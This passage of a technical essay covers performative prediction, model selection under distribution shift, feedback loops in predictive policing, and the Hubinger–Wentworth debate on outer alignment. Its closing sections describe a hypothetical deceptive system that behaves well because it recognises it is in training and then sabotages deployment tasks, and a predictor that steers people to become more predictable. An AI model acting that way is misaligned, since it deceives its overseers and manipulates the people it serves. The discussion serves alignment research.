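
A developer who can't correct for a shift can often use held-out accuracy to predict which model will perform best after it. Across many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also have higher accuracy after a shift, a pattern that researchers call *accuracy on the line*. Where this pattern holds, the training and deployment distributions rank models in much the same order, so it matters little which one is used to compare them.

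Two recent papers argue that the pattern depends heavily on the choice of test cases. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) identified conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on misleading cues, like the ink marks. The pattern disappears under those conditions, but most of the leading datasets they examined don't meet them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of cases where the pattern reverses and models with higher held-out accuracy do worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the shifted test set. Because the groups were selected for showing reversals, the results don't establish how often a developer would encounter one by chance, but they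 do show that a reassuring overall average can hide reversals in large groups of cases.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies shifts in which the link between a record's source and its label changes. Across five training runs, accuracy for the worst-served group before the shift was a poor predictor of the same measure afterwards. The size of the shift was a much better predictor, explaining 86 to 97 per cent of the variation. Knowing the size of a shift therefore helps to forecast how much it will reduce accuracy, but not to choose between models facing the same shift.

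The most encouraging recent results are in *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026), which ranks models using only images from the training distribution. Its score compares a model's outputs on matched pairs, such as two chest X-rays of the same patient, with its outputs on random pairs. The score is one minus the ratio of the average squared difference for matched pairs to that for random pairs, so a chest X-ray model scores well if its outputs depend more on the patient than on incidental features of the image. Among 44 chest X-ray models, the rank correlation between this score and performance on three outside datasets was 0.84 to 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings. Among 27 models for everyday pictures, it reached 0.98 on a dataset of objects seen from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

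However, ordinary held-out performance predicted the X-ray results about as well, with no statistically significant difference on those three datasets. The new score added some information about which models would do better or worse than their held-out performance suggested. On a fourth dataset, which covered only pneumonia, the correlation was 0.31, rising to 0.66 when Mahbub and Biswas calculated the score from the pneumonia outputs alone. The theory behind the score assumes that the right answers stay the same, so the score works best where held-out accuracy was already a fair guide. It also only ranks the models, and a hospital also needs to know how often the chosen model will be wrong.

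Other methods estimate a model's accuracy from its behaviour on unlabelled deployment cases, such as its confidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that most of these methods rely only on the model under test, whose outputs become less trustworthy under the same shift they are meant to assess. It therefore uses a second, more general model as well. Checking answers on a sample of real deployment cases remains the most dependable method, but such cases usually become available only once some system is in use.

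### Which system's deployment?

Deployment cases may depend on which system was running. Koh and colleagues limited their benchmark to settings where the distribution is independent of the model, and they named recommendation and fraud detection among the uses where it depends on the model. Fraudsters, for example, adapt to the detector they face. Importance weighting has the same limit, since the weight q(x)/p(x) assumes the same q(x) for every candidate.

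Suppose Model 1 fails on 30 per cent of rare cases, and people with such cases stop using it until they make up only a tenth of its users. They keep using Model 2 and make up half of its users. If a developer tests both models on cases from Model 2's deployment, Model 1 does worse, failing on 16 per cent of them while Model 2 fails on 8 per cent. Model 1 does better on cases from its own deployment, where its failure rate is 4.8 per cent and Model 2's is still 8 per cent. Both sets of cases come from real use, and a larger sample from either deployment would only confirm the ranking already found there.

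## Judging on the distribution the system brings about

Advocates of performative risk would score each model on its own users. Model 1 then scores better than Model 2, but only because many of the people it served worst have left.

The argument for judging a system on the distribution it brings about is that this counts the errors that will occur. Once a developer deploys Model 1, its performance on Model 2's users is hypothetical. This standard also holds developers responsible for their systems' effects, since a model can look accurate on old records and then make matters worse. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conjecture that every significant social prediction problem involves some influence of this kind.

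### A bank that raises the risk it predicts

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default for a loan applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely.

Suppose applicants of a certain type default 10 per cent of the time at the ordinary interest rate and 20 per cent at the high rate. The bank has always forecast 20 per cent for them and charged the high rate. On its records, that forecast has an average squared error of 0.16, while a forecast of 10 per cent has 0.17, so the old forecast looks better. But if the bank switched to forecasting 10 per cent, it would charge the ordinary rate, 10 per cent would default, and the squared error would be 0.09. Either forecast comes true once the bank acts on it, but the bank can't learn this about the lower forecast from records of loans made only at the high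 rate.

Researchers call the function D, which gives each model its induced distribution, the *distribution map*. If ℓ(θ; z) is the loss of model θ on a case z, the performative risk is

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(θ; z) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

The model appears twice in this formula because it makes the predictions and also affects which cases occur. If the bank can choose only between these two forecasts, the performative optimum is the forecast of 10 per cent.

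The bank could perhaps avoid this problem by predicting default separately for each interest rate, as Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest. They consider it harder to deal with applicants who change their finances to suit the model, for instance by altering their payment patterns. Patterns that used to indicate a reliable borrower may then stop doing so.

### The result of an intervention

Perdomo and colleagues define D(θ) by an intervention, as the distribution that would result if somebody set the model's parameters to θ. Selecting the old cases in which the forecast was low doesn't give the same distribution. The bank's low-risk applicants may have had secure jobs, so their repayment record doesn't show how well other applicants would repay at the ordinary interest rate.

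Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, already averages over the situations the system brings about. Its usual objective is the *expected return*, the average total reward over the courses of events that occur when the system follows its policy. Changing the policy changes which situations count towards the average. If a CoinRun agent always dies at the first enemy, the obstacles further along the level don't affect its return. The average also depends on the environment in which the developer runs the agent, so an agent with a high return in a simulator may get a low one in the real world.

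Perdomo and colleagues point out that any problem in their framework can be rewritten as reinforcement learning, where deploying a model is an action and a low loss is the reward. One difference is that the developer sees the cases that follow as well as the score, and can test other models on those cases.

### Learning and steering

Let φ be the model that was running when the developer collected the existing data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model θ into two parts:

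PR(θ) = loss of θ on D(φ) + (loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ)).

Learning lowers the first part, the new model's loss on existing data. Steering lowers the part in brackets, the change in loss caused by deploying the model.

In the biased-coin example, deployment lowers the loss of the model with slope 0.2 from 0.210 to 0.194, and that of the performative optimum from 0.228 to 0.184. The optimum's loss is 0.018 higher on the old tosses but falls by 0.028 more when deployment changes the coin, so its advantage comes entirely from changing the coin.

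The size of each part depends on which model produced the existing data. If the optimum is already running, both models have a loss of 0.183 on the tosses it induces. The optimum's steering term is then zero, because its influence is already in the data, and switching to slope 0.2 would raise the loss to 0.194. A platform that had steered its users for years could therefore look, on its own recent records, as if it only predicted them.

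### How much a firm can steer

A system can steer people only if they respond to it. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change in people's data that the firm can cause. To calculate it for a video platform, an investigator would estimate how much each possible change to the recommendations would shift each viewer's data, then average over the viewers for each change. The largest of these averages is the platform's performative power, P.

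Hardt and colleagues prove that the best model on existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the optimum's, where L is the greatest change in loss per unit of change in the data. A firm with little power therefore gains little from steering and can train on the data it has. When P is larger, the bound may be too loose to be informative. If the coin forecaster can choose any slope from 0 to 1/2, it can change at most one toss in ten, so P is 0.1, and L is 1. The bound allows a gap of 0.4, but the actual gap is 0.011.

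Competition can remove this power. In one of the paper's theoretical models, two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none. In another, each firm's model ends up close to a performatively stable one as the number of firms grows, whereas colluding firms would choose the performative optimum.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an estimate of how much Google Search could influence a shopping-comparison site's search traffic. Online experiments found that consistently ranking a top result lower could reduce its traffic by as much as 66 per cent. The estimate assumes that 80 per cent of the site's search referrals come from Google, and that 70 per cent of those arrive while the site is in one of the top two places. If the average effect is cautiously set at 80 per cent of the 66 per cent reduction, Google could influence about 30 per cent of the site's search traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66).

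### Why the optimum is hard to find

Calculating a new model's performative risk requires knowing how the world would respond to it. To confirm that a model is the optimum, a developer would have to compare it with every other model, each on its own induced distribution. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that would allow this comparison. Most experiments add an invented response to an ordinary dataset, so they show how well a method works if people respond that way. Real responses can also be slow. Loan applicants may take years to adjust, while traffic may adjust to a new forecast within hours.

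Another obstacle is the shape of the performative risk. Developers usually train a model by adjusting its parameters in small steps that lower the loss. If the loss is *convex*, or bowl-shaped, this leads to the lowest point. On any fixed set of coin tosses, squared error is convex in the slope θ, but the performative risk may not be. Suppose that μ = 0.02 and ε = 0.8, so the coin is almost fair by itself but follows the forecast closely. The performative risk is then

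1/4 − 0.04θ − 0.6θ²,

which is an upside-down bowl. If the slope can range from −1/2 to 1/2, the risk is 0.12 at the lower end and 0.08 at the upper end. A developer who starts at −0.1 and keeps taking small steps downhill will finish at −1/2 and miss the optimum.

The available methods deal with these obstacles by making assumptions about D. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic proved in 2021 that performative risk is convex under certain conditions, mainly that the loss is convex in both the data and the parameters, and that the model shifts or stretches the data by amounts linear in its parameters. A developer can then minimize the risk in small steps, and one who doesn't know D can find the direction of each step by trying slight variations of a model in use.

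A method by Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner assumes only that similar models bring about similar distributions and that small changes in a case have small effects on the loss. After deploying one model, the developer tests all the others on the resulting cases. If a model is similar to the deployed one, its performative risk must be close to its loss on those cases, so the developer can reject some bad models without deploying them. But the search needs far more deployments as the number of parameters grows. The guarantee that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report implies that halving the average excess loss takes about 8 times as many deployments with one parameter, and up to about 4,000 times as many with ten.

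Deploying a few varied models, fitting a mathematical model of D to the results, and calculating the optimum from it is often more efficient. More data reduce sampling error, but not the error from wrongly describing how people respond. The usual assumption about loan applicants is that they are perfectly rational and know exactly how the bank's model works. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, within a broad class of assumptions about applicants' behaviour, the usual assumption leads to the optimum with the highest *social burden*, the cost that qualified people bear to get accepted.

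### When only outcomes respond

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) simplifies the problem by assuming that a prediction about a person can change only that person's outcome. Its example is the early-warning systems that American school districts use to identify students who may not graduate. A prediction may lead to extra help and so change whether a student graduates, but it can't change the student's past test scores.

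Let p(x, ŷ) be the probability of a good outcome for a person with features x who receives the prediction or decision ŷ. If the developer knew p, they could find the optimum simply by calculating the expected loss of every possible ŷ for each x and choosing the ŷ with the lowest loss. They would not need to search through whole models, and the method would work however strong or irregular the influence of ŷ on the outcome was.

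The true p may be too complicated to learn. Kim and Perdomo prove that a simpler substitute exists which leads to decisions almost as good as those of the best rule in a chosen class. This substitute, which they call a *performative omnipredictor*, works for a whole set of losses, so a school district could change its objective within that set without learning a new substitute.

Their method for learning it requires data in which decisions were assigned at random. If a district has always helped the students with the lowest scores, its records don't show how those students would have done without help. To find out, the district would have to withhold help from some of them at random. The assumption also fails when students compete for the same tutors, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, because a prediction about one student affects another's chances.

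### Changing people and learning from them

Influence also makes it harder to learn from data. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who retrains a model on a sample of n people, up to m of whom change in response to its predictions. They prove upper limits on how much worse the model can do on the wider population than the best model for that population. These limits grow with the share m/n. If that share stays fixed, collecting more data doesn't bring them to zero, whereas the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality keeps shrinking.

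In the worst case, the sample and the population respond to a model in opposite ways. Suppose a navigation company tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco, who follow its advice and make its forecasts come true. It then releases the model to the whole Bay Area, where drivers go against the advice and make the forecasts wrong. The test results would be misleading no matter how many San Francisco drivers took part.

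Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the theory with 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. After 14 days, the records of 1,816 of them, about 3 per cent, had changed. With 95 per cent confidence, a model retrained on the changed records would have a loss on the original population at most 0.30 higher than on those records. Sampling error accounted for 0.01 of this worst-case figure and the changes for 0.29. Forecasting 50 per cent for everyone gives a loss of 0.69. The calculation treats the changes as responses to a model, although the researchers had no record of actual predictions.

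In a partly simulated version, Rodemann and colleagues assigned between 1 and 50 per cent of jobseekers to training that was assumed always to work. The guarantee weakened as the training helped more people. An employment agency might reasonably accept a weaker guarantee, since its purpose is to get people into work. They advise developers to keep the model that was trained before anyone reacted to it, and to use the reactions in the sample to estimate how strongly the population will respond.

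### Making people easier to predict

The main objection to performative risk is that a system can lower its loss by making people more predictable, which may not be good for them. Hardt and colleagues mention a video platform that rewards creators for consistency so that their audiences are easier to predict, or that recommends addictive content to increase viewing.

The bank example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the bank could also charge a punitive rate at which 95 per cent of these applicants would default. If it forecast 95 per cent and charged that rate, its forecast would be correct, with a squared error of 0.0475. This is lower than the 0.09 for the 10 per cent forecast, because near-certain default is easier to predict than occasional default. The performative optimum would now be to charge the punitive rate, and almost all of the applicants would default.

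Defenders can reply that the fault lies in the loss. As Kim and Perdomo explain, squared error measures accuracy, not whether the outcomes are good. The bank could add a penalty c for every default, which would make the total loss 0.09 + 0.1c for the 10 per cent forecast and 0.0475 + 0.95c for the 95 per cent forecast. The ordinary rate then gives a lower loss whenever c is more than 0.05. With an omnipredictor, the bank could compare the effects of several values of c before choosing one.

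When a system drives people away, those who leave drop out of the average, so assigning a value to each outcome is not enough. The developer also has to choose a group of people in advance and count what happens to all of them. Suppose that half of 100 potential users have rare cases. About 44 of them abandon Model 1, which fails about 3 of the people who stay, while Model 2 keeps everyone and fails 8. Model 2 is better if the developer counts each departure as more than 0.12 of a failure.

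The reply therefore requires developers to foresee which changes matter and decide how much each should count. If they leave out a harm, the model with the lowest performative risk may be one that causes it. Lenders could easily make this mistake, because a default also impoverishes the borrower, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say supervised learning typically leaves out this harm.

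## Judging by whether a model is best on the data it produces

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model on the data it produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. Under this criterion, a model gets no credit for changing people.

Unlike optimality, stability can be checked by a developer, and without deploying another model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how to collect data under current conditions, find the model that fits the data best, and see whether the deployed model fits the data equally well.

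A stable model also takes account of its own effects. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that in 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that public economic forecasts could not do this, because any authoritative forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast will still come true if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. If both are numbers between 0 and 1, the graph of outcome against forecast is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a unit square to the right edge. Any such curve must touch the diagonal where the outcome equals the forecast.

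### Stability and optimality side by side

Perdomo and colleagues express both standards with one quantity, the *decoupled performative risk*. DPR(φ, θ) is the average loss of model θ on D(φ), the data that result from deploying model φ. Then

θ is stable if DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′) for every model θ′;

θ is optimal if DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ′, θ′) for every model θ′.

The table gives the decoupled risk for the three models of the biased coin.

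| Deployed model | Loss of slope 0.200 | Loss of slope 0.250 | Loss of slope 0.333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 0.200 | 0.1940 | 0.1925 | 0.2011 |
| Slope 0.250 | 0.1900 | 0.1875 | 0.1944 |
| Slope 0.333 | 0.1833 | 0.1792 | 0.1833 |

Each row compares the models on one set of data. Slope 0.25 is stable because it has the lowest loss in its own row. The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, contains the performative risks, and slope 0.333 is the optimum because its risk is the lowest. But slope 0.25 has a lower loss in the bottom row, so a developer who deployed the optimum and then retrained would abandon it.

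### When retraining converges

Each time a developer retrains the coin model on fresh tosses, the gap between the model's slope and the stable slope of 0.25 shrinks to a fifth of its previous size, because a change in the forecast's slope changes the coin's slope by a fifth as much.

Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that retraining converges in this way under three conditions. The loss must be *γ-strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards in the model's parameters at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. It must also be *β-smooth*, meaning that its gradient (the slope that training follows downhill) changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the parameters. The distribution map must be *ε-sensitive*, meaning that if two models' parameters differ by one unit, the distributions they induce differ by at most ε in earth mover's distance, the least average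 distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point. To see why, suppose two developers deploy models a distance r apart. Their data differ by at most εr, so the gradients differ by at most βεr. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, the best models on the two sets of data are at most βεr/γ apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the developers' models by at most εβ/γ. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so this factor is ε = 0.2, the same as the rate above.

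Without strong convexity, retraining may never converge, even if the model has only a weak influence on the data. Suppose a model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = 0.01θ, and the loss is yθ. For any fixed nonzero y, the loss is linear in θ, so the best model is at one end of the range. If y is positive, retraining gives θ = −1, which makes y negative, so the next round gives θ = 1. The models then alternate between −1 and 1 forever, even though θ = 0 is stable.

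### How close stable models are to the optimum

Perdomo and colleagues prove in a second theorem that every stable model is within 2Lε/γ of every optimum, where L is the greatest change in loss per unit of change in the data. For the coin with slopes from 0 to 1/2, L is 1, so the bound is 0.2, while the actual distance is 0.083.

The bound can be too loose to be useful. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example where retraining converges to the worst model available. In a one-parameter version, θ lies between −1 and 1, every data point is z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. The best model on given data has θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, and the model approaches the stable point at 0. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. The theorem allows a distance of 1.5 between the stable model and an optimum, and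 every model in the range is within 1 of 0, so the bound rules out none of them. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas confirmed and never learn how those ideas would fare outside.

How much this counts against stability depends on one's view of steering. With μ = 0.02 and ε = 0.8, retraining the coin model leads to a slope of 0.1 and a loss of 0.24, while a slope of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.08. But the steeper forecast has a lower loss because it makes the coin more lopsided, and someone who objects to steering would not want to reward that.

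### When no stable model exists

Perdomo and colleagues also give an example with no stable model, in which a school forecasts a student's chance of graduating and helps the student only if the forecast is below 1/2. Students who get help graduate, and the others don't. After a forecast of 0, the student gets help and graduates, so retraining raises the forecast to 1. The next student gets no help and doesn't graduate, so retraining lowers the forecast to 0. The forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever and is as wrong as possible every time.

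Simon's argument fails here because the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 at the cut-off, so the curve can skip over the diagonal. Jumps like this are common because doctors and schools often act when a predicted risk crosses a threshold.

Even when a stable model exists, finding it may be infeasible. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one is *PPAD-complete* once εβ/γ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but probably have no efficient general method for finding it. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by deviating alone. The result holds even for squared error and a distribution that shifts linearly with the model. With an error tolerance of 0.001, the problem already becomes hard at a ratio no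 greater than 1.07.

The proof turns other hard problems into searches for a stable model. Suppose that deploying θ puts all the data at a single point g(θ), and that the loss is the squared distance between the model and the data. The best model on those data is g(θ) itself, so a model is stable when it is a *fixed point* of g, meaning g(θ) = θ. Finding a Nash equilibrium also means finding a fixed point, but of some other function T. Anagnostides and colleagues choose a g that moves θ only a small part of the way towards T(θ). This g has the same fixed points as T and an εβ/γ close to 1, but the solution has to be more precise.

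They also proved a limit that doesn't depend on any conjecture about PPAD. If a developer can learn only by deploying a model and finding the best model on the resulting data, the number of deployments needed can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Both results concern the worst case. They rule out a method that works quickly for every way the data might change in response to a model, but ordinary applications may be easier.

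### Choosing among models at random

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both obstacles by letting the developer use a random mixture of models. A school district could draw a model at random for each student, who would respond to that model's forecast. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on all the data the mixture produces.

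They proved that any *no-regret algorithm* produces a stable mixture for any distribution map. Such an algorithm repeatedly chooses a model, sees a case and adjusts the model. Over many rounds, its average loss becomes no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight, even if an opponent picks each case after seeing the current model.

For squared error in the graduation example, it is enough to retrain on all past outcomes instead of only the latest one. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. They settle around 1/2, and about half of the students graduate. The average loss approaches 1/4, and no constant forecast could do better on those outcomes. An equal mixture of the forecasts 0 and 1 is not stable, because its average loss is 1, while a constant forecast of 1/2 would have a loss of 1/4 on the same outcomes.

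The proof considers a run of T rounds, in which each deployed model produces one case. By the no-regret guarantee, the deployed models' average loss on those T cases exceeds that of any fixed model by at most the total regret divided by T. This bound carries over from the observed cases to the full distributions because each case is a fair draw from the distribution its model induces, so the chance errors average out to zero. The uniform mixture of the T models is therefore stable to within the same margin. The argument holds however the world responds, because the guarantee already covers an opponent who sees each model first.

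The mixture also has drawbacks. Two students with identical records may get different forecasts, so one may get help while the other does not. Some models in the mixture may also do badly on the data they produce, since the guarantee covers only the average.

The result also needs a loss for which a no-regret algorithm exists. The usual algorithms require the loss to be convex in the model's parameters, which neural network losses generally are not. In a follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved that without convexity there may be no stable mixture. For example, suppose the outcome always equals the forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 − (outcome − forecast)², which is lower the further the forecast is from the outcome. Every mixture then has a loss of 1, but on the data it produces, at least one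 of the constant forecasts 0 and 1 would have a loss of 3/4 or less.

### Reducing the number of deployments

The follow-up is mainly about the number of deployments. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. With gradient descent on a convex loss, the no-regret method needs about four times as many deployments to halve the margin of error.

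The new method needs roughly d × log(1/margin) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. Halving the margin adds a number of deployments roughly proportional to d, instead of multiplying the total. After each deployment, the developer measures the average gradient of the loss on the new data and uses it to eliminate part of the space of models still under consideration. Once the remaining space is small enough, the developer can calculate the weight of each tested model in the mixture without further deployments.

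Farina and Perdomo proved that no method can do much better when high accuracy is required on worst-case distribution maps. The approach is plausible for a credit score with a dozen parameters, but this lower bound is discouraging for a model with millions.

They also showed that the randomness is unnecessary if εβ/γ is at most 1 and the other conditions of the 2020 theorem hold. In that case, the developer can average the parameters of all the models in the new method's mixture to get a single stable model.

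### Retraining on a model's own outputs

Ordinary retraining can still work when a model strongly influences the outcome, if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* calls this part the *stable signal*. Suppose a video's watch time is 0.1 times its quality plus 0.9 times the platform's prediction, because the platform promotes videos that it expects people to watch. For a video of quality 1, retraining from a prediction of 0 gives predictions of 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on, approaching 1. The predictions come to reflect quality, although quality has only a tenth of the direct influence on watch time.

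If the feedback coefficient were 2 instead of 0.9, the predictions would grow without limit. A penalty on large predictions can prevent this. With a penalty coefficient of 4, the predictions converge under retraining to 0.033 times the quality. These predictions are far too low, but they rank the videos correctly.

Even the ranking can be wrong if feedback differs between videos. Suppose one video has a signal of 1 and a feedback coefficient of 0.2, while another has a signal of 0.8 and a coefficient of 0.5. Without a penalty, the stable predictions are 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 and 0.8/(1 − 0.5) = 1.6, so the video with the weaker signal ranks first.

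The same paper applies the idea to language models that learn partly from text written by their predecessors. Here the stable signal is text from a fixed source of real data. If a tenth of each new training set is real and the latest model wrote the rest, every round of training removes a tenth of the gap between the model's next-word probabilities and those of the real text. After 22 rounds, less than a tenth of the original gap remains.

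Keeping old data makes this much slower. If the developer adds the same mixture each round to a pool that retains all earlier data, the gap after t rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−0.1). Reducing the gap to a tenth would take more than ten billion rounds. The slowdown matters only if the first model was wrong, since a pool that begins with only real text leaves no gap to close.

These calculations assume unlimited data and perfect training, so they leave out a main cause of *model collapse*, the deterioration researchers have observed in models trained repeatedly on generated data. A finite sample of generated text can miss rare phrases, and a model trained only on that sample may never produce them. The calculations also assume that the real text stays the same. If people pick up words from language models, as the study of spoken English suggests they may, the models also influence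 new human text.

If the training data contains no real text, the idealised model doesn't change, because it already fits its own output perfectly. Every such model is therefore stable, however poor its text.

### Predictive policing

The main objection to the stability criterion is that a stable forecast can be self-fulfilling and harmful. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses past crime records to direct police patrols. Officers discover crimes only where they go, and their discoveries become the next training data.

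Suppose a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11 per cent chance in district B. The police first divide their patrols equally, then allocate them in proportion to the latest crime records. After one round, B accounts for 52.4 per cent of recorded crimes and gets the same share of the patrols. It then accounts for 54.8 per cent of recorded crimes, because it has more patrols and each patrol there is slightly more likely to find a crime. After 49 rounds, B gets 99 per cent of the patrols.

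Ensign and colleagues proved that the system also sends all patrols to B in the long run when the records accumulate and each day's destination is random. If the two districts have equal crime rates, the eventual division of patrols depends on chance and on the initial records.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using police records and estimates of drug use. Allocating patrols by the estimated crime rates would have sent 56.7 per cent of them to the first district, but the model came to send nearly all of them there. Crimes reported by residents weaken this feedback loop. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight and both follow the true rates, their formula gives the first district about 60 per cent of patrols. That is fairly close to the correct share, but they suspect that real reporting is less accurate than this assumes.

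When all patrols go to B, the forecast that all recorded crime will be in B is exactly right. It is performatively stable, so retraining would not correct it. The opposite forecast, which sends every patrol to A, is also stable. The bank example has the same problem. Forecasts of 10, 20 and 95 per cent all come true once the bank acts on them, and the stability criterion gives no reason to prefer one to another. The 2020 theorem guarantees a unique stable model only when the model's influence on the data is weak.

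Defenders of stability can reply that it is meant to guarantee consistency, not welfare. No available model fits the current data better than a stable one, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say that a different model might still have a lower loss once deployed. Farina and Perdomo say that common learning algorithms prevent runaway feedback loops, by which they mean endless cycles of retraining. Ensign and colleagues use the same phrase for police patrols that drift away from the true crime rates, and that drift can end at a stable forecast.

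Replacing stability with performative risk would not help the neglected district, because the problem is treating recorded crime as if it were all crime. If the loss measures how well the system predicts where crimes are recorded, sending every patrol to one district reduces the loss to zero.

Ensign and colleagues correct the records instead. If police visit one district 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, the system discards 90 per cent of the crimes they discover in the first and 10 per cent of those in the second. With two districts, this cancels the effect of the patrols on the records, much as importance weighting corrects for cases that are too common in training. In the simulations, the allocation of patrols then settled around the correct shares. The correction requires knowing how likely police were to visit each district, and it still assumes that they find crimes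 in proportion to how often crimes occur.

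## Judging on everything the system will ever meet

Ensign and colleagues could tell that the patrols had drifted only because they compared them with estimates of the true crime rates, which the software's own records no longer reflected. Advocates of the widest standard would judge every objective against the world as it is. They ask which systems would do best on the objective across everything those systems will ever meet, given unlimited data and training. They consider the objective good if all of those systems would behave well.

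The main argument for this standard is that it distinguishes a bad objective from a failure to train a system to pursue the objective. If a developer rewards a factory system only for the number of paperclips it makes, the objective is bad, and more data and better training would only make the system pursue paperclips more effectively. Evan Hubinger, who defended the standard in 2020, also argued that it helps developers prepare for better training methods. As these methods improve, systems get closer to the best possible score, and an objective that worked for weaker systems may turn out to have loopholes. This danger is smaller if systems with the best possible score behave well, although a system could still go wrong before reaching that score.

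The true environment includes the world's response to the system, so a system can affect its score by steering that response. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* (Finnveden, 2021) considers a system that predicts everything a camera will record, while people act on its predictions. It might achieve the lowest loss with predictions that lead people to make the world more predictable. The best-scoring system would then behave badly, so under this standard the developer should reject the loss.

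### Hubinger's definition

Hubinger called an objective outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", are at least trying to do what we want. He explained in a footnote that such a model must have the lowest possible loss on every data point it ever encounters. A system that learns by acting must instead have the optimal policy for the environment it actually experiences.

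"Infinite data" here means data that includes every case the system will ever meet, which an endless supply of training cases may not. A driving system could train forever in a simulator without driving on a real road. The lava reward passes Shah's test but would fail Hubinger's if the robot ever came across lava, because the best-scoring robot would step into it.

### The dispute with Wentworth

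John Wentworth drew almost the opposite conclusion from a similar definition. His argument, in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), has three steps:

1. An objective is good only if every system that is optimal on it behaves well.
2. A system is optimal if no other has a higher expected reward on the training distribution.
3. A system that behaves badly in deployment either is optimal in this sense or isn't. If it is, the objective is at fault. If it isn't, training failed to find the best system.

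Hubinger accepted the first step but rejected the second. He said in the discussion of Wentworth's post that he meant the expectation to cover all data, including deployment.

Suppose an honest system and a deceptive one both complete 1,000 training tasks, the deceptive one because it recognises that it is in training. Each then gets another 1,000 tasks in deployment, which the honest system completes and the deceptive one sabotages. Judged on the training tasks alone, both score 100 per cent, so the deceptive system is optimal and Wentworth blames the objective for accepting it. Judged on all 2,000 tasks, the deceptive system scores 50 per cent and the honest one 100, so Hubinger blames the training process for producing the deceptive system.

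Under Hubinger's definition, deception in deployment is never a failure of the objective, because a deceptive system must misbehave on some case and every case counts. One participant objected that a system could give the right output for every input while its computations hacked the machine it ran on. Hubinger replied that such effects could count as part of the output.

Wentworth's own example is evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success in their ancestral environment. Wanting birth control did not reduce reproduction there, because none was available, but it does today. He concludes that the objective was at fault, since reproductive success in the old environment was a poor guide to reproductive success in the new one. If the objective covers both environments, as Hubinger's definition requires, people who use birth control are not optimal, and the fault lies with evolution's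 search. Wentworth does recognise some failures of search, such as gene variants that bias reproduction so that offspring are more likely to inherit them, and that persist even when they make the organism somewhat less fit.

### Two diagnoses, two remedies

The diagnosis affects what a developer tries to fix. Wentworth would fix the rule that selects systems. In *Confucianism in AI Alignment* (2020), he compares training to a company that chooses managers by their results in tests and exercises. Some candidates game the tests, but even if all of them were honest, the company would still favour people whose habits happened to fit the loopholes. Similarly, a developer who eliminated every scheming system could still select one that did the same harm by accident. Wentworth's remedy is an objective and training process on which any possible system that scores well would also perform well in practice.

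Judging an objective on everything the system will ever meet is very demanding. A commenter on Wentworth's second post describes a driving simulator that is realistic except for small flaws, such as perfectly spherical water drops. A system could drive well whenever the drops are spherical and crash otherwise. Removing every flaw is impractical, so something other than the training data has to favour the safe system. Ngo, another AI safety researcher, made a related complaint that Wentworth's definition would in practice make every problem a fault of the objective. Wentworth answered that training and deployment can differ if the system's design handles the differences that matter, and he mentioned methods that learn causal structure. But such methods change how the system learns and can leave its reward function unchanged.

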